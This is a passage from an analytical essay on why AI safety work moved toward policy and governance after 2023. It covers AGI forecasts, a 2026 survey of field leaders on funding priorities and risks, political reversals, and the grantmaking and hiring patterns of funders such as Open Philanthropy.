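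Forecasts varied enough that people could choose one that suited them. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus gave 2028 and 2040 for its two questions, a group of forecasters with strong records on shorter-range questions gave 2060 for a task of intermediate difficulty, and a small group of AI experts gave 2046 (Hadshar). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* later found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates, but none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

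### What the field's leaders wanted in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

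Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas as most needing significantly more resources. The top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about 9 people. If everyone had picked three areas at random, each area would have been chosen by about 21%.

Respondents chose three areas that needed much more resources, not the best overall split. Someone could want technical research to keep the largest share of the field's money and still leave it off the list, especially since technical funding was already rising very fast. The options also divided political work into several parts, so a respondent who cared about policy could choose three kinds of it. The low score for technical research is still informative, but it can't show that leaders valued a policy researcher above an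 alignment researcher.

Respondents also rated whether particular risks should get more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. The risk of people using AI to seize power scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of 59 respondents wanted more work on it. A takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

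That split counts somewhat against the view that short timelines simply drive people away from alignment, but "misaligned AI" here is a risk that either technical research or a treaty to halt AI could reduce. A respondent with short timelines who wanted more work on it may have had either in mind. The published results don't include the most helpful comparison, which is how support for technical research and for policy differs between people with short and long timelines.

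One respondent wanted to lay the groundwork for the strongest possible response from society to a serious but survivable AI accident. That is almost exactly what Kingdon's advocates do while they wait for a political opening. It also makes sense for someone with short timelines, if the accident comes early enough.

Critics thought the sample was too narrow. One well-known researcher estimated that it represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, because the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with them. Several popular essays circulated beforehand had also argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, and that topic then ranked first. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays, and that participants had themselves voted for some of the most prominent ones. Another critic listed five groups with distinct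 views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The survey is best read as the opinion of one influential part of the field three years after the shift began. It is better evidence of whether support for policy lasted than of where that support came from.

### Did governance work shrink when politics turned?

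Governance work kept growing through the political reversal. GovAI's research team and fellowships grew in 2025, and MIRI expanded its public campaigns. The leaders surveyed a year after the Paris summit still put advocacy and policy at the top. If people had gone into governance only because politicians were friendly in 2023, more of them should have left by then.

The spending of the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, fits the political opening explanation better. It greatly increased its technical grants in 2025, after a disappointing year for policy. But it had also built a bigger technical team by then, so it would probably have spent more on technical research even if Biden's executive order had survived.

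The reversal is only a partial test, because some political openings remained. California and New York passed laws, EU duties came into force, and Britain kept its institute. An advocate who moved from a lost federal campaign to a state one could still have been following political opportunity. Many advocates also recast their existing ideas in terms of national security. This is a standard move in Kingdon's account, in which advocates keep the same solution and attach it to whatever problem officials now care about.

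Timelines also changed while politics did. By late 2026 some people in the field expected superintelligence within about two years, which gave them a new reason to stay in policy. People may also have stayed because leaving is hard. A lawyer who joined a think tank in 2023 can't switch to interpretability research when a president repeals an executive order, and an organisation with a three-year grant for policy research will usually finish it. A better test would compare the choices of newcomers who could have done either kind of work before and after the reversal, but no one has published those figures.

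### Causes that fit neither explanation

Open Philanthropy's shortage of technical grantmakers would have favoured governance even if forecasts and politics had stayed the same. Its overall growth also mattered, because a growing funder can add governance grants without anyone deciding that alignment has failed. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said it had more than doubled its staff to about 110 in two years and nearly doubled its annual giving to over $750 million, though its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered only half the loss. After these changes, it decided to expand its work on global catastrophic risks.

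AI companies also changed the balance by hiring alignment researchers away from non-profits and universities, so governance people made up a larger share of those who remained. Someone looking only at non-profits could conclude that researchers were leaving technical work, when many had only changed employer.

Concern about new kinds of risk also drew people towards policy. Solving alignment would not stop a dictator from using obedient AI to hold power permanently, and might make it easier. Someone who worries mainly about that has a reason to work on laws and institutions whether AGI is 3 years away or 30. This concern probably explains more of the support for policy in 2026 than of the moves into policy in 2023, when public debate in the field was mostly about AI escaping human control.

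### Individuals, organisations and funders

Shorter timelines and a political opening together best explain the shift among researchers who already worked on alignment. Akash's post shows that short timelines and pessimism had made some of them want to slow AI before ChatGPT, and events in 2023 made it possible for them to work with governments. Geoffrey Irving feared that AI was outpacing safety research, but he could not have taken his new job before Britain created it. One counterexample is Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, who stepped down from running it to work full time on AI safety, although Epoch AI lists his median for transformative AI as 2060, twenty years later than Cotra's. That estimate may have been out of date by the time he moved.

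Newcomers probably responded more to the political opening than to shorter timelines. Many had no alignment career to give up, and jobs that civil servants and lawyers could apply for, such as those at the UK taskforce, were new. Their beliefs about timelines may have determined whether they cared about AI at all, but jobs and public attention better explain why so many entered governance after 2023.

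The answer differs by organisation. MIRI was pessimistic before the political opening, which gave it a way to act on that pessimism. The government institutes came out of the opening, and few of the ministers who created them seem to have been thinking about when AGI would arrive. 80,000 Hours gave more weight to jobs, neglected work and new risks than to timelines, at least in its published reasons.

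Neither shorter timelines nor a political opening explains funders' decisions well. Open Philanthropy backed CSET almost four years before ChatGPT, and governance grants rose in 2021 while a prominent forecast of AGI's arrival was moving later. Open Philanthropy had expected pressure on governments to grow, so its early grants look most like a bet on a future opening. Its later balance between governance and technical research depended at least as much on whom it managed to hire as on timelines or politics.
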